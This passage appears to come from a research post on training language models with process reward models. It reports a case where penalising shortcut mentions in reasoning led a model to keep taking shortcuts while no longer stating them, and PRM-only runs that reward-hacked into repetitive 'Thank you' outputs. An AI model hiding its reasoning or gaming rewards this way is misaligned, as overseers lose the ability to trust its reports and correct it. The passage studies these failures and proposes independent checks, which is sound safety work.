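An accident at Google shows that this can happen. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the full account, and Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. According to the results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2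 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

A PRM used as a reward could have a similar effect. Suppose a policy writes "I'll guess that 54 rolls are left" and the PRM gives this step a low score. Training can then teach the policy to do the calculation, or to keep guessing without writing that it guessed. Either change raises the PRM's score, so a rising average score during training is weak evidence that the reasoning has improved.

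The danger is greatest for the long, informal thinking that comes before an answer, because a reader often has no other evidence of how the model reached its result. But if a policy leaves a necessary step out of a finished proof, the gap is visible, and a strict enough PRM can reject the proof. It may therefore be safer to train on scores for the final solution and leave the thinking unscored, although some of the training pressure could still carry over to the thinking.

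Only some rewards on written reasoning do this kind of damage. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies rewards as "in conflict", "orthogonal" or "aligned". When a model had to track coin flips, a conflicting length penalty led it to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. By this reasoning, a PRM that rewards only sound steps should do little harm as long as sound steps are also the best way to get the answer. The conflict arises when an unsound method earns more reward, which is also when an accurate view of the model's reasoning matters most.

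### What a sound test would need

To find out whether a PRM is safe to train against, a tester needs solutions from the current policy, because solutions from before training contain few of the patterns that the policy learns later. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a mistake at least once when it occurs in 1 per cent of solutions, the tester needs 299 solutions. Hard2Verify's annotators spent 90 minutes on each solution. At that rate, reading all 299 would take about 450 hours, and the tester would have to start again as the policy changed.

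Most of the checking therefore has to be automatic and independent of the reward. In their PRM-only runs, Cheng and colleagues recorded whether each final answer was right but did not train on the result, so they could see correctness fall while the PRM's reward rose. Answer checks that form part of the reward are less useful, because the policy is also learning to satisfy them. Separate problems with known answers would work better.

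Answer checks alone would have missed the repetitive responses that led to the collapse at step 365, and they also miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Human readers could focus on the solutions the PRM scores highest, because false approvals there do the most damage. The tester should also track simple properties of the text, such as length, repetition and number of steps.

These checks have to continue throughout training. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, but their policy collapsed within five steps. Measures that take little compute should run at every update, and people should read samples at regular intervals and whenever the PRM's reward and the independent check begin to diverge. The equivalent for search is to increase the number of candidates gradually and see whether accuracy keeps rising, because a PRM that works well with 8 samples may fail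 with 64.

At its best checkpoint, PURE's PRM-only policy was as accurate as the one trained with answer checks, but after step 270 it was learning to write "Thank you". A useful comparison would train the same policy several times with the PRM and several times with answer checks alone, then report both the best and the last checkpoint of each run.
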